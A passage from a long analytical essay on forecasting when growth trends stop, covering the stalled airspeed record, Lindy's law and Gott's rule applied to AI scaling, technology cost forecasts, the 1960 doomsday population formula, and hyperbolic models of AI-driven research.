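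Relativity rules out infinite speed, whatever the engine. But the speed of light did not stop the curve, because at about 670 million miles an hour it is 15 doublings above orbital speed. Astronauts returning from the Moon in 1969 traveled at almost 25,000 miles an hour, only half a doubling above orbital speed, and nobody has gone appreciably faster since. On his blog, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes a later chart by George Whitesides, then head of Virgin Galactic, in which vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed, which Kelly called a "big if."

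### Why the airspeed record stopped

Aircraft speeds leveled off even further below any physical limit. The fastest propeller aircraft had reached about 470 miles an hour by 1939. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, a problem jet engines avoid. The jet-powered Gloster Meteor set a record of 606 miles an hour in 1945, and in 1953 the Douglas Skyray raised it to 753.4, according to an engine maker's advertisement in Air & Space Forces Magazine (1953). In July 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, flew at 2,193 miles an hour, a record for crewed jets that has stood for fifty years.

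The top speed of aircraft doubled about every 12 years from 1903, when it was 30 miles an hour, to the record set in 1976. Extending that trend to 2026 would have predicted about 41,000 miles an hour, which is fast enough to leave Earth. Aircraft have something close to a natural speed limit at orbital speed, where they no longer need wings to stay up. The trend would have reached that limit in about 2011, but it ended 35 years earlier, when the record was still three doublings below orbital speed.

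Heat makes high speed difficult. *Confessions Of An SR-71 Blackbird Pilot* (Altman, 2026) gives the aircraft's speed as Mach 3.3. At that speed, the engine inlet slows the cold air of the stratosphere and heats it to more than 400 degrees Celsius. But this limit applies to one kind of engine, and successor engines existed. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at more than nine times the speed of sound with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. Nobody paid to develop either aircraft into a faster crewed jet.

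Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) write in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* that the Blackbird's airframe can go beyond its known top speed, and they suggest that NASA may have good reason to try new engines. NASA had just removed a Blackbird from display, as D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026) reported in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* The type last flew in 1999. Roblin (2026), in *The Case Against Resurrecting the Mach 3 SR-71 Blackbird*, argues against a revival, citing lost expertise, $600 million in destroyed spare parts and cheaper uncrewed alternatives. Regaining the speed of 1976 would now take a restoration project, so a practical limit can evidently fall as well as rise.

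People at the time had reasons to expect aircraft speeds to keep rising. In a 1967 passage quoted in deepplum's *Conservatives*, F. H. Clauser observed that engineers were invariably too conservative about aircraft and other machines, because the problems in front of them made them imagine "a natural barrier ahead." Clauser was right about the earlier forecasts, much as Moore was right about the limits that chips had passed. But the airspeed record had less than ten years of growth left. Past false alarms are a reason to distrust engineers who announce a barrier, though they don't guarantee that anyone will buy the next engine.

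Kurzweil attributes the levelling off of transportation to a declining need for travel. In his reply to Lanier, he describes transportation as "resting at the top of an S-curve" because communication technology now meets many of its purposes, and says that exponential growth applies specifically to the processing and movement of information. His explanation is plausible for business meetings but less so for freight. The economist John Quiggin reported in a 2005 review, reposted in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), that he waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken a century earlier.

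The explanation also narrows the law. Six months before the reply, Kurzweil had written that it "applies to all of technology." If it covers only information technology, the stalled speed of aircraft is no longer a counterexample. But aircraft are exempted because demand for faster travel weakened, and demand for computing could weaken too. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a LessWrong post, objects that he seems to have chosen examples that fit the law and left out technologies that broke it. A fair estimate of how often successors arrive must include those technologies.

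For computing, the unsettled part of the argument is demand. Kurzweil's mechanism depends on spending continuing to grow as computing gets cheaper, which happens only if people buy enough extra computing to outweigh the fall in price. In a note added to the review in November 2026, Quiggin observed that use of AI was growing fast as its price fell, but questioned whether it would grow fast enough to bring in the revenue that data center builders expect. He thought it slightly more plausible that it would not, and that the data center boom would then come to "a shuddering halt," with the limits of physics still many doublings away.

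## Estimating how long a trend will last when its ceiling is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know how high a ceiling is, or whether a successor technology is coming, can still consider how long trends tend to last. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in May 2026 in reply to people who dispute AI forecasts on the grounds that growth must hit a ceiling. He dated the start of rapid AI scaling to 2019, assumed he knew nothing else about it, and calculated a 22 percent chance that the trend would end within two years.

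The rule behind Alexander's figure adds an assumption about how long trends last to the record of past growth, so the figure is only as reliable as that assumption. It therefore doesn't contradict the ceiling argument, which holds that the record alone cannot show when growth will slow.

### Gott's rule and Lindy's law

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think his visit fell near the beginning or end of its life, so he gave even odds that he was seeing it in the middle half, which meant it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle says that an observer's position is probably not special.

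The general formula takes a few lines. Suppose a trend has lasted t years and will last T years in all, so the fraction of its life already over is t/T. If today is a random moment in that life, every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that the fraction is at most t/(t + s). The chance of this is

P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

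AI scaling has lasted 7 years (t = 7), so its chance of lasting at least two more (s = 2) is 7/(7 + 2), or about 78 percent.

Writers often call this Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot took the name from an anecdote about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. The essayist Nassim Taleb popularized it with the example that a book that has been in print for forty years can expect to stay in print for another forty. Ord (2023) works out the mathematics in *The Lindy Effect* and traces a closely related rule to Pierre-Simon Laplace. If someone has drawn n white balls in a row from an urn of unknown contents, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next is black.

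When Laplace's rule is applied to time, its answer depends on the unit chosen. After a decade without an earthquake, it gives a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade if each draw represents a decade, but 52 percent if each draw represents a year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) remove this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* by making the unit ever smaller. The answer then approaches 50 percent, and their formula is the same as Gott's.

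### What "on average" means

Astral Codex Ten says that a mysterious trend should continue "on average" for as long as it has lasted already. In the formula behind the 22 percent, seven years is the median remaining life, so the trend is as likely to last longer than that as to end sooner. The mean is infinite, because very long remaining lives are too likely for it to be finite. For example, a seven-year-old trend has a 1 percent chance of lasting another 693 years. If we count every remaining life above 100 years as exactly 100, the mean is 19 years. With a cutoff of 1,000 years it is 35, and each further tenfold increase in the cutoff adds about 16 years.

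An average of seven years requires a different formula. Ord shows that the average and the median cannot both always equal the age, so anyone who uses Lindy's law has to choose which one does. He also describes a mechanism that Taleb suggested, in which an object's hidden health drifts randomly until it falls below some minimum. The table applies all three versions to AI scaling.

| Version of Lindy's law | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left | Average time left |
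|---|---|---|---|
| Average time left equals age | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Median time left equals age | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| Health drifts at random | 12% | 21 years | infinite |

The three versions use the same seven years of data. Alexander's choice is a reasonable middle one, but he doesn't argue for it, and he admits that he doesn't know what his assumed distribution means for AI.

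### When a longer record raises confidence

In the earlier example with 20 possible doublings, each completed doubling made the next one less likely to succeed, whereas Lindy's law implies that each makes the next more likely to succeed. The difference comes from what the forecaster believed about the ceiling before looking at the record.

Suppose one forecaster knows roughly where the ceiling is and thinks the bend is equally likely to come at any doubling from the 31st to the 50th. Forethought estimated about this much room for AI software. Each completed doubling uses up some of it. A second forecaster does not know even roughly how many doublings are possible, and applies Lindy's law to the number completed so far.

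| Doublings completed | Chance of five more, ceiling roughly known | Chance of five more, Lindy's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 67% |
| 30 | 75% | 86% |
| 40 | 50% | 89% |
| 45 | 0% | 90% |

The second forecaster grows more confident as the trend survives, because long survival is evidence that the risk of a bend is low. Ord writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Suppose every doubling carries the same risk of a bend, but nobody knows whether that risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. A trend with a 50 percent risk would hardly ever complete 40 doublings, so one that has completed 40 probably has the 1 percent risk, and had it from the start.

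Lindy's law needs a particular kind of ignorance about the ceiling. The forecaster must think a ceiling between 10 and 20 doublings up is twice as likely as one between 20 and 40, and that one twice as likely as one between 40 and 80. In levels, the first range runs from a thousandfold to a millionfold, and the last from a trillionfold to a trillion trillionfold. A forecaster who thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be in any order of magnitude has a different kind of ignorance. Every order of magnitude takes the same number of doublings, so the bend is equally likely at each doubling, as in the 20-doublings example, and confidence falls as the record lengthens.

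Even a rough idea of the limit changes the forecast. Suppose we were sure that AI scaling could not last more than another 30 years. Lindy's law gives a 19 percent chance that it will last longer than that. If we rule out that possibility and rescale the remaining probabilities, the chance that scaling ends within two years rises from 22 to 27 percent. The median remaining time falls from seven years to a little under five, and the average, which was infinite, becomes about 7.4 years.

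### Where the forecast comes from

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves restated his long-standing objection to Gott's derivation, which is that the random-moment argument works only for someone who does not know how old the thing is. A dog picked at random has an even chance of being in the first half of its life, but that does not give a particular twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24.

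According to Caves, knowing the age only lets a forecaster rule out total lifetimes shorter than that age and rescale the probabilities of the others. The same rule applied to bend dates in the ceiling argument. So if t/(t + s) is the right forecast, it follows from what the forecaster believed about total lifetimes before the trend began.

He also says the rule is justified if we believe that trends lasting 20 to 40 years are half as common as those lasting 10 to 20, that the number halves again for trends lasting 40 to 80 years, and so on at every scale. A phenomenon that follows this pattern has no characteristic lifespan. He thinks the rule is the best bet when nobody can identify such a lifespan, and a poor one otherwise.

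To press the point, he offered Gott a bet in 1999. He had collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008.

Gott replied in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He accepts Caves's correction when data on comparable lifetimes exist, but not when the forecaster starts from complete ignorance. That leaves little in dispute in practice, because people know a lot about dogs and something about technological trends.

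Gott's limits have held up in tests, but they are too wide to be much help in estimating how long AI scaling will last. When his paper appeared in May 1993, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the limits he had set with 95 percent confidence. The limits also held for about 94 percent of the 313 world leaders then in power. They put the remaining duration anywhere from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for AI scaling would be from about nine weeks to 273 years.

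Ord explains why the rule passes such tests so easily. Suppose that in each year of every person's life, someone estimated that the person would live as many more years as they had already lived. Half of the estimates would be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of human lifespans. The estimates would still be bad, since they would imply that babies had only months to live and 80-year-olds had another 80 years.

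### Does AI scaling fit the rule?

Alexander's illustration is a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. Someone who happens to walk past arrives at a random moment, but people who ask about a trend may not. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. When a trend attracts more attention as it grows, people instead tend to ask about it near its end. If the number of people asking how long it will last doubles every year, three quarters of everyone who ever asks will do so in its last two years. A random person among them would have to put the chance of the trend ending within two years at 75 percent, by the same kind of reasoning that gave 22 percent.

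The estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. Astral Codex Ten calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice and mentions 2017 as an alternative, which would reduce the 22 percent to 18. The figure would be 12.5 percent counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and about 55 percent counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

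*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, recommends averaging the results from several plausible starting dates. For these four dates, the average is 27 percent. Averaging is better than picking one date, but the result still depends on which dates are included. A forecaster could also start in 2012 and count the arrival of large-scale training in 2019 as a change of trend. With one past break in 14 years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 23 percent chance of another within two years, nearly twice the chance for an unbroken trend of the same age.

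The LessWrong post mainly criticizes Laplace's rule for ignoring what people knew at the start. The rule would have given a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons. The post suggests basing the starting probability on comparable cases instead. If comparable technology trends had a 10 percent chance of ending in their first year, the corrected rule would give a seven-year-old trend an 11 percent chance of ending within the next two years, compared with 20 percent under the original rule.

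Comparable cases can narrow the forecast at the far end as well. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the records of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the two-term limit and the odds of reelection, death and resignation narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. The Constitution set a ceiling that forecasters could not have inferred from Clinton's time in office alone, and using it gave a better upper limit than Gott's rule did.

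Choosing past trends to compare with AI is harder because technological trends have lasted for very different lengths of time. The airspeed record rose for 73 years and processor clock speeds for about 33, while transistor counts are still rising after more than 60 years. A trend in AI spending also has an identifiable time scale, because the AI Futures Project calculates that revenue could not keep growing at its recent rate much beyond 2031. Caves would not use Gott's rule when such a time scale can be identified.

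It is also unclear whether a trend can have an age in the way a wall can. A wall is either standing or not, but growth can slow gradually, so someone has to decide how much slowing counts as the end. Taleb limits Lindy's law to things without a natural upper bound on their lives, which would exclude any trend with a ceiling. In Ord's analysis, however, a longer past can predict a longer future even if the risk of ending rises over time, as long as nobody knows how large the risk is and it does not rise too quickly. The effect disappears if the risk rises exponentially.

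Exponential growth can produce that kind of risk. If each doubling of AI spending carries the same unknown risk of a bend, the risk per year is constant and Lindy's law holds. But if the risk comes with each additional billion dollars, the risk per year rises exponentially, because every doubling adds twice as many billions as the one before. Gott's formula then applies to the level the trend has reached instead of its age, and it gives even odds for each further doubling, however many there have been. A quantity that doubles every seven months would have only a 9 percent chance of growing for two more years without a bend.

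Seven years at that rate amount to twelve doublings in a row. Someone using the level version at the start would have given that a 1 in 4,096 chance, so the record is strong evidence against that version. But the record does not show that the risk per doubling is constant, because a limit on electricity or investment would have had no effect while spending was small.

### The burden of proof

Astral Codex Ten demands that critics who have a model of AI progress show how it differs from existing models, and that those who treat AI as a black box explain why they reject Lindy's law as the default.

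Critics who confidently predict that AI progress is about to stop are claiming that the chance is much higher than 22 percent, and they should explain why.

But Lindy's law gives the trend only about a 60 percent chance of lasting until the end of 2030 and a 41 percent chance of lasting ten more years. A forecaster who treats AI as a black box, and whose prediction requires ten more years of steady growth, should therefore expect to be wrong. A forecaster who is more confident than that needs a model as much as the critic does. A critic who claims only that the trend *might* stop before the level in question is already right, because Lindy's law implies the same thing.

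The rule also forecasts how long the present rate of growth will last, not how far AI will get. Progress could slow in 2028 and still reach the same level in 2040. The odds that AI eventually reaches that level are therefore somewhat better than the formula gives, unless growth slows because it is close to a ceiling.

Alexander regards Lindy's law as a last resort. He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it, and he reports that forecasters who study data centers and algorithms expect scaling to continue at its present rate for at least a few more years. Those studies carry more weight than the 22 percent because people can check in advance the reasons they might be wrong.

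### Calling the end too early and too late

In the United Nations projections described earlier, falling birth rates leveled off too early. South Korea's rate may finally have flattened in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

Forecasts for solar power have erred in both directions. In 2014 the International Energy Agency published an optimistic scenario in which solar panels would generate 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11 percent in its previous estimate. Solar supplied about 7 percent by 2024, so its share would have to double only a little more than once in the remaining 26 years to reach 16 percent.

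*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared the agency's scenario with a simple extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5 percent a year for thirty years, and total energy use by 2.6 percent. If both rates continued, solar would supply 20 percent of all energy by 2027. The paper presented this as an illustration, not a forecast. The same calculation gives solar about 8 percent of all energy by 2024, but the true share was roughly 3 percent. Growth had slowed, though much less than the agency expected.

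For nuclear power, by contrast, a projection from its growth up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic, according to Farmer and Lafond. They also report that for several decades experts estimated the cost of American nuclear power at about a third of the actual figure.

Anyone can pick examples like these to support either side, so a fair test has to make the same kind of forecast for many technologies and count all the results. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of chemicals. They made forecasts from each possible past date by extending the average rate of change over the previous five years, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs up to 20 years later.

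The errors grew with the forecast's reach in a regular way. If τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate, the average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the underlying rate. A longer history (a larger m) shrinks the second term but not the first. With five years of history, the typical error is about nine times as large for a forecast 20 years ahead as for one a year ahead.

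The forecast for solar panels was based on 33 years of history. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents, with a 95 percent range extending a factor of about eight in either direction. The forecast gave a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

They found no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted. This is good evidence for extrapolating about a decade ahead, of a kind that a single trend's record cannot provide. Lindy's law, applied only to the years of data behind each forecast, would have greatly underestimated how long the trends would last, since it gives a six-year-old trend a 77 percent chance of ending within 20 years.

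However, this test makes extrapolation look more reliable than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. The data also cover costs rather than production, which Farmer and Lafond warn seems more likely to depart from exponential growth.

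Other tests have had similar results. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) cites one in which the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly, typically by 2.5 percent for each year ahead. The test also compared Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. Wright's law performed slightly better.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the same two laws and found that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them is therefore little extra evidence that a forecast is right.

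The technologies that improved fastest were also the least predictable. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of producing milk in the United States fell by about 2 percent a year, with typical yearly fluctuations of the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year and typically fluctuated by a factor of 2.3. If AI follows this pattern, forecasts of its progress need much wider margins of error than forecasts for most of the technologies tested.

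## Growth formulas that reach infinity on a date

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts extended a steady percentage rate of change. In some records the percentage growth rate has itself been rising, and extending that rise gives a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. In the best-known forecast of this kind, world population reached infinity in November 2026, a date that has now passed.

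### The formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with what happens in other species. As numbers grow, mates become easier to find, but competition for food and space more than cancels the advantage. The growth rate therefore falls, and the population follows a logistic curve. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. Humanity then acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population plays it better. On this view the growth rate rises with the number of people, N:

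dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/p)

If p is 1, this is the hyperbolic rule. The solution is

N = B/(t₀ − t)^p

where a and B are constants and t₀ is the date on which N becomes infinite.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula to them. They found that p was 0.990 ± 0.009, B was 179 billion, and t₀ was 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent.

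With p so close to 1, each doubling takes half the time that remains before t₀. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time instead of a half, which does not follow from its own equation.)

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Von Foerster looked near the center of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reprints part of a report from the journal *Science*. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since the range of error is eleven years wide.

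The authors sounded confident about the range. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extend the evidence "only 4 percent" beyond the last data point.

That extension was 4 percent when measured in years, but infinitely long when measured in doublings. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ and 2.8 billion in 1960, which is just under five doublings in nearly two thousand years. It then gives infinitely many doublings in the next 67 years.

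### Sixty-six years of results

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions. The last column shows exponential growth from the actual 1960 population at 1.8 percent a year, roughly the rate of the late 1950s.

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual population | Exponential at 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
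| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

For more than thirty years, the formula underestimated world population. Demographers had disliked it from the start, and in 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability." It did fail, but demonstrating this took far longer than Dorn expected. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers, *Papers on World Population*, includes Umpleby's own 1987 paper, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's first loss of accuracy to about 1993.

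By then, however, growth had been departing from the formula for well over a decade. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that the percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Under the formula, the rate should have kept rising, to an average of 2.4 percent a year in the 1980s and 3.1 percent in the 1990s. The actual rates were about 1.8 and 1.5 percent. Population had grown faster than the formula predicted between 1960 and the mid-1970s, so it stayed above the projection until the 1990s.

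Anyone who compared only the totals in 1987 would have judged the formula a success. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the slowdown years earlier, because a total adds up all past growth and responds slowly when growth changes. The same is true of any forecast of accelerating growth, so it is better to test such a forecast by checking whether growth is still accelerating as predicted.

The formula is wrong even at the latest date in its error range. Moving t₀ to that date, the middle of 2032, and leaving the other constants alone still gives almost 15 billion people in 2020. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive chart, reports that a date around 2100 and a p of 1.17 also give a "reasonably nice fit" to the eye. Judging a fit by eye is a loose test, but the post illustrates how far the stated error of 5.5 years understated the uncertainty, because that figure covered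 only scatter in the estimates and assumed the formula was right.

### Smaller families

Three kinds of limit could have stopped the growth, and they would have acted at very different times.

Room to stand would have come last. One day before t₀ the formula gives about 62 trillion people, which leaves each of them roughly two square meters of land. Pregnancy would have interfered somewhat earlier. As critics pointed out at the time, a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. The formula's doubling time falls below nine months in the spring of 2025, at about 120 billion people. (The true limit is stricter, because only some of the population can be pregnant at once.)

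Instead, people had fewer children. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and that annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The population doubled from 2 billion in 1926 to 4 billion in 1974, then took another 48 years to double again to 8 billion. Under hyperbolic growth, the second doubling would have taken half as long as the first. The population is currently projected to peak at 10.3 billion toward the end of this century.

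Population growth slowed while the world could still feed more people, and when the population was about a ten-thousandth of the number that would fit standing up. Someone who had calculated the physical limits perfectly in 1960 would have learned almost nothing about when growth would slow. They needed information about families. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) describes finding some of it in von Foerster's papers. In November 1960, a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated." She was pregnant again in middle age and had no reliable birth control. Her letter, which contains no mathematics, was a better guide to the cause of the slowdown than the equation was.

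*Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a ceiling to the existing equation by multiplying the growth rate by a term that falls to zero at some maximum population. The corrected curve no longer reaches infinity, and it fits recent data. But several choices of the constants fit the data, and the fitted maximum reflects how many children people have had recently. It could change if people chose to have a different number, as Americans did after Pearl and Reed fitted their curve.

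### Did the authors believe it?

Von Foerster probably did not mean the infinite population as a forecast. His paper's subtitle makes it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not expect it to happen and wanted to draw attention to accelerating growth. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat," a control mechanism to hold the population steady, which would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, or limiting the average family to "just a little above two children."

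Both happened, almost to the digit. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families therefore applies to the equation but less to the paper, which recommended exactly that. As MacEachern points out, the paper left open whether birth control or coercion would reduce family size.

Von Foerster's intentions were hard to read. He had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in print as if it were serious. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the paper's larger point was that past data will not predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

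Rocha was replying to the economist Javier Birchenall, who had described the failure in *Science* that October as a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances." Both think the extrapolation was bound to fail, and they disagree more about von Foerster than about forecasting. Rocha's reading fits the paper's last page, but it fits less well with the passage on Charlemagne and Napoleon, or with the "considerable confidence" of von Foerster and his coauthors that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) acknowledges that they were largely right about food, and adds that in dozens of countries the worry is now about too few births.

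### What an infinite value proves

The ceiling argument is strongest against formulas of this kind. If the ceiling is ten times higher, exponential growth takes 3.3 more doubling times to reach it, but hyperbolic growth reaches it only slightly later.

Suppose the Earth could hold 100 billion people. The 1960 formula would reach that number in January 2025. It would reach a limit of one trillion in September 2026, and a limit of ten trillion about six days before t₀. An exponential that doubled every 34 years would take 113 years for each tenfold increase. A critic in 1960 could therefore have been wrong about the limit by a factor of a hundred and still have correctly predicted that the formula would fail by November 2026.

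Any limit on population, however high, is a reason to believe that the formula will fail before the date on which it predicts an infinite population. Pollock calls this kind of reason a rebutting defeater. Against a forecast of a finite population, the existence of a limit is only what he calls an undercutting defeater, which weakens the support for the forecast without being a reason to believe it is false. Knowing only that a limit existed therefore gave no reason to think that the formula would fail at 6 billion people instead of 60 billion.

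Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes in the infinite value. Physicists usually take an infinity in a model as a sign of where the model breaks down and some omitted effect takes over. The model may be very good until then. A hyperbola probably fails sooner than an exponential, but it may climb just as high before it fails, because it rises so fast toward the end. A hyperbola that described AI progress for three years and through ten orders of magnitude would be extremely useful, even if it failed in the fourth year.

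This reply is sound, but Ord says that a hyperbola has to predict better than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential. The population formula did so over the two thousand years before 1960, because the growth rate rose. After 1960, the exponential in the table was closer to the actual population at every date, so the formula's good fit over five doublings did not hold for a sixth.

### From people to AI systems

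In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why population growth accelerated for so long. He modeled population and technology together over a million years, with growth rates roughly proportional to the number of people. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology supports more people. This loop depends on prosperity leading to more births, but in the twentieth century prosperity began leading to fewer.

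Research by AI systems could restore the feedback loop without more births. If software can do research, a company that earns more money can buy more chips and run more copies of the software. Buying chips would replace the link that failed for human populations. This is a reason to consider hyperbolic models of AI even though the population formula failed, but it does not show that the new loop is strong enough for growth to accelerate.

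Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out a simple version in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky used the same sum. In it, AI systems take over the work of doubling computing speed, and each doubling halves the time that the next one takes:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Forethought's midpoint estimate leaves room for about 40 doublings of AI software. If software doubled on Solomonoff's schedule, the fortieth would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, an implausible speed. Real chips have also needed more and more researchers and money for each improvement, which the sum leaves out.

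### The exponent r

Most recent models replace the sum with an equation in which one number determines the kind of growth:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If r is 1, it grows exponentially. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a specific date. The population formula has an r of about 2.01.

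Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 40 doublings | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 | 2.5 million | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 | 209 | never |
| 1 | equal | 10 | 40 | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 | 14 | 14.9 |
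| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | half as long | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising r above 1 makes the formula reach infinity on a date, but the finite part of the curve changes only gradually. With r at 1.01, the first 40 doublings take 35 years, instead of 40 with r at 1, and infinity is 145 years away. Changing r from 1 to 1.01 barely affects a forecast of a particular level, while changing it from 0.9 to 1.1 affects the forecast a great deal.

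The exponent comes from two opposing effects, which Ord takes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work. Output rises with the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1. A second number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

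If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers is no longer fixed. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With the amount of computing held constant, the exponent becomes

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the harder problems. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2, and it falls to 0.8 if the two values are swapped. David Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find amounts to a claim that β is large. The AI Futures Project's median case, in which each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, corresponds to an r of about 0.74.

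Ord points out that this model describes cheaper AI labor, not greater intelligence. A company could end up with an enormous number of AI researchers, each no better than the first.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with r, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation and is not true of accelerating growth in general.

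Write the speed of progress as any function f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all the steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral has a finite value, the formula reaches infinity on a date. If it does not, A may grow faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date. (In both cases f must stay above zero, or growth stops.)

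The standard example is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises forever, though slowly. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Starting from about 2.7 and measuring time in years, A reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and 5 × 10²³ after four. Such a curve could arise if each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers.

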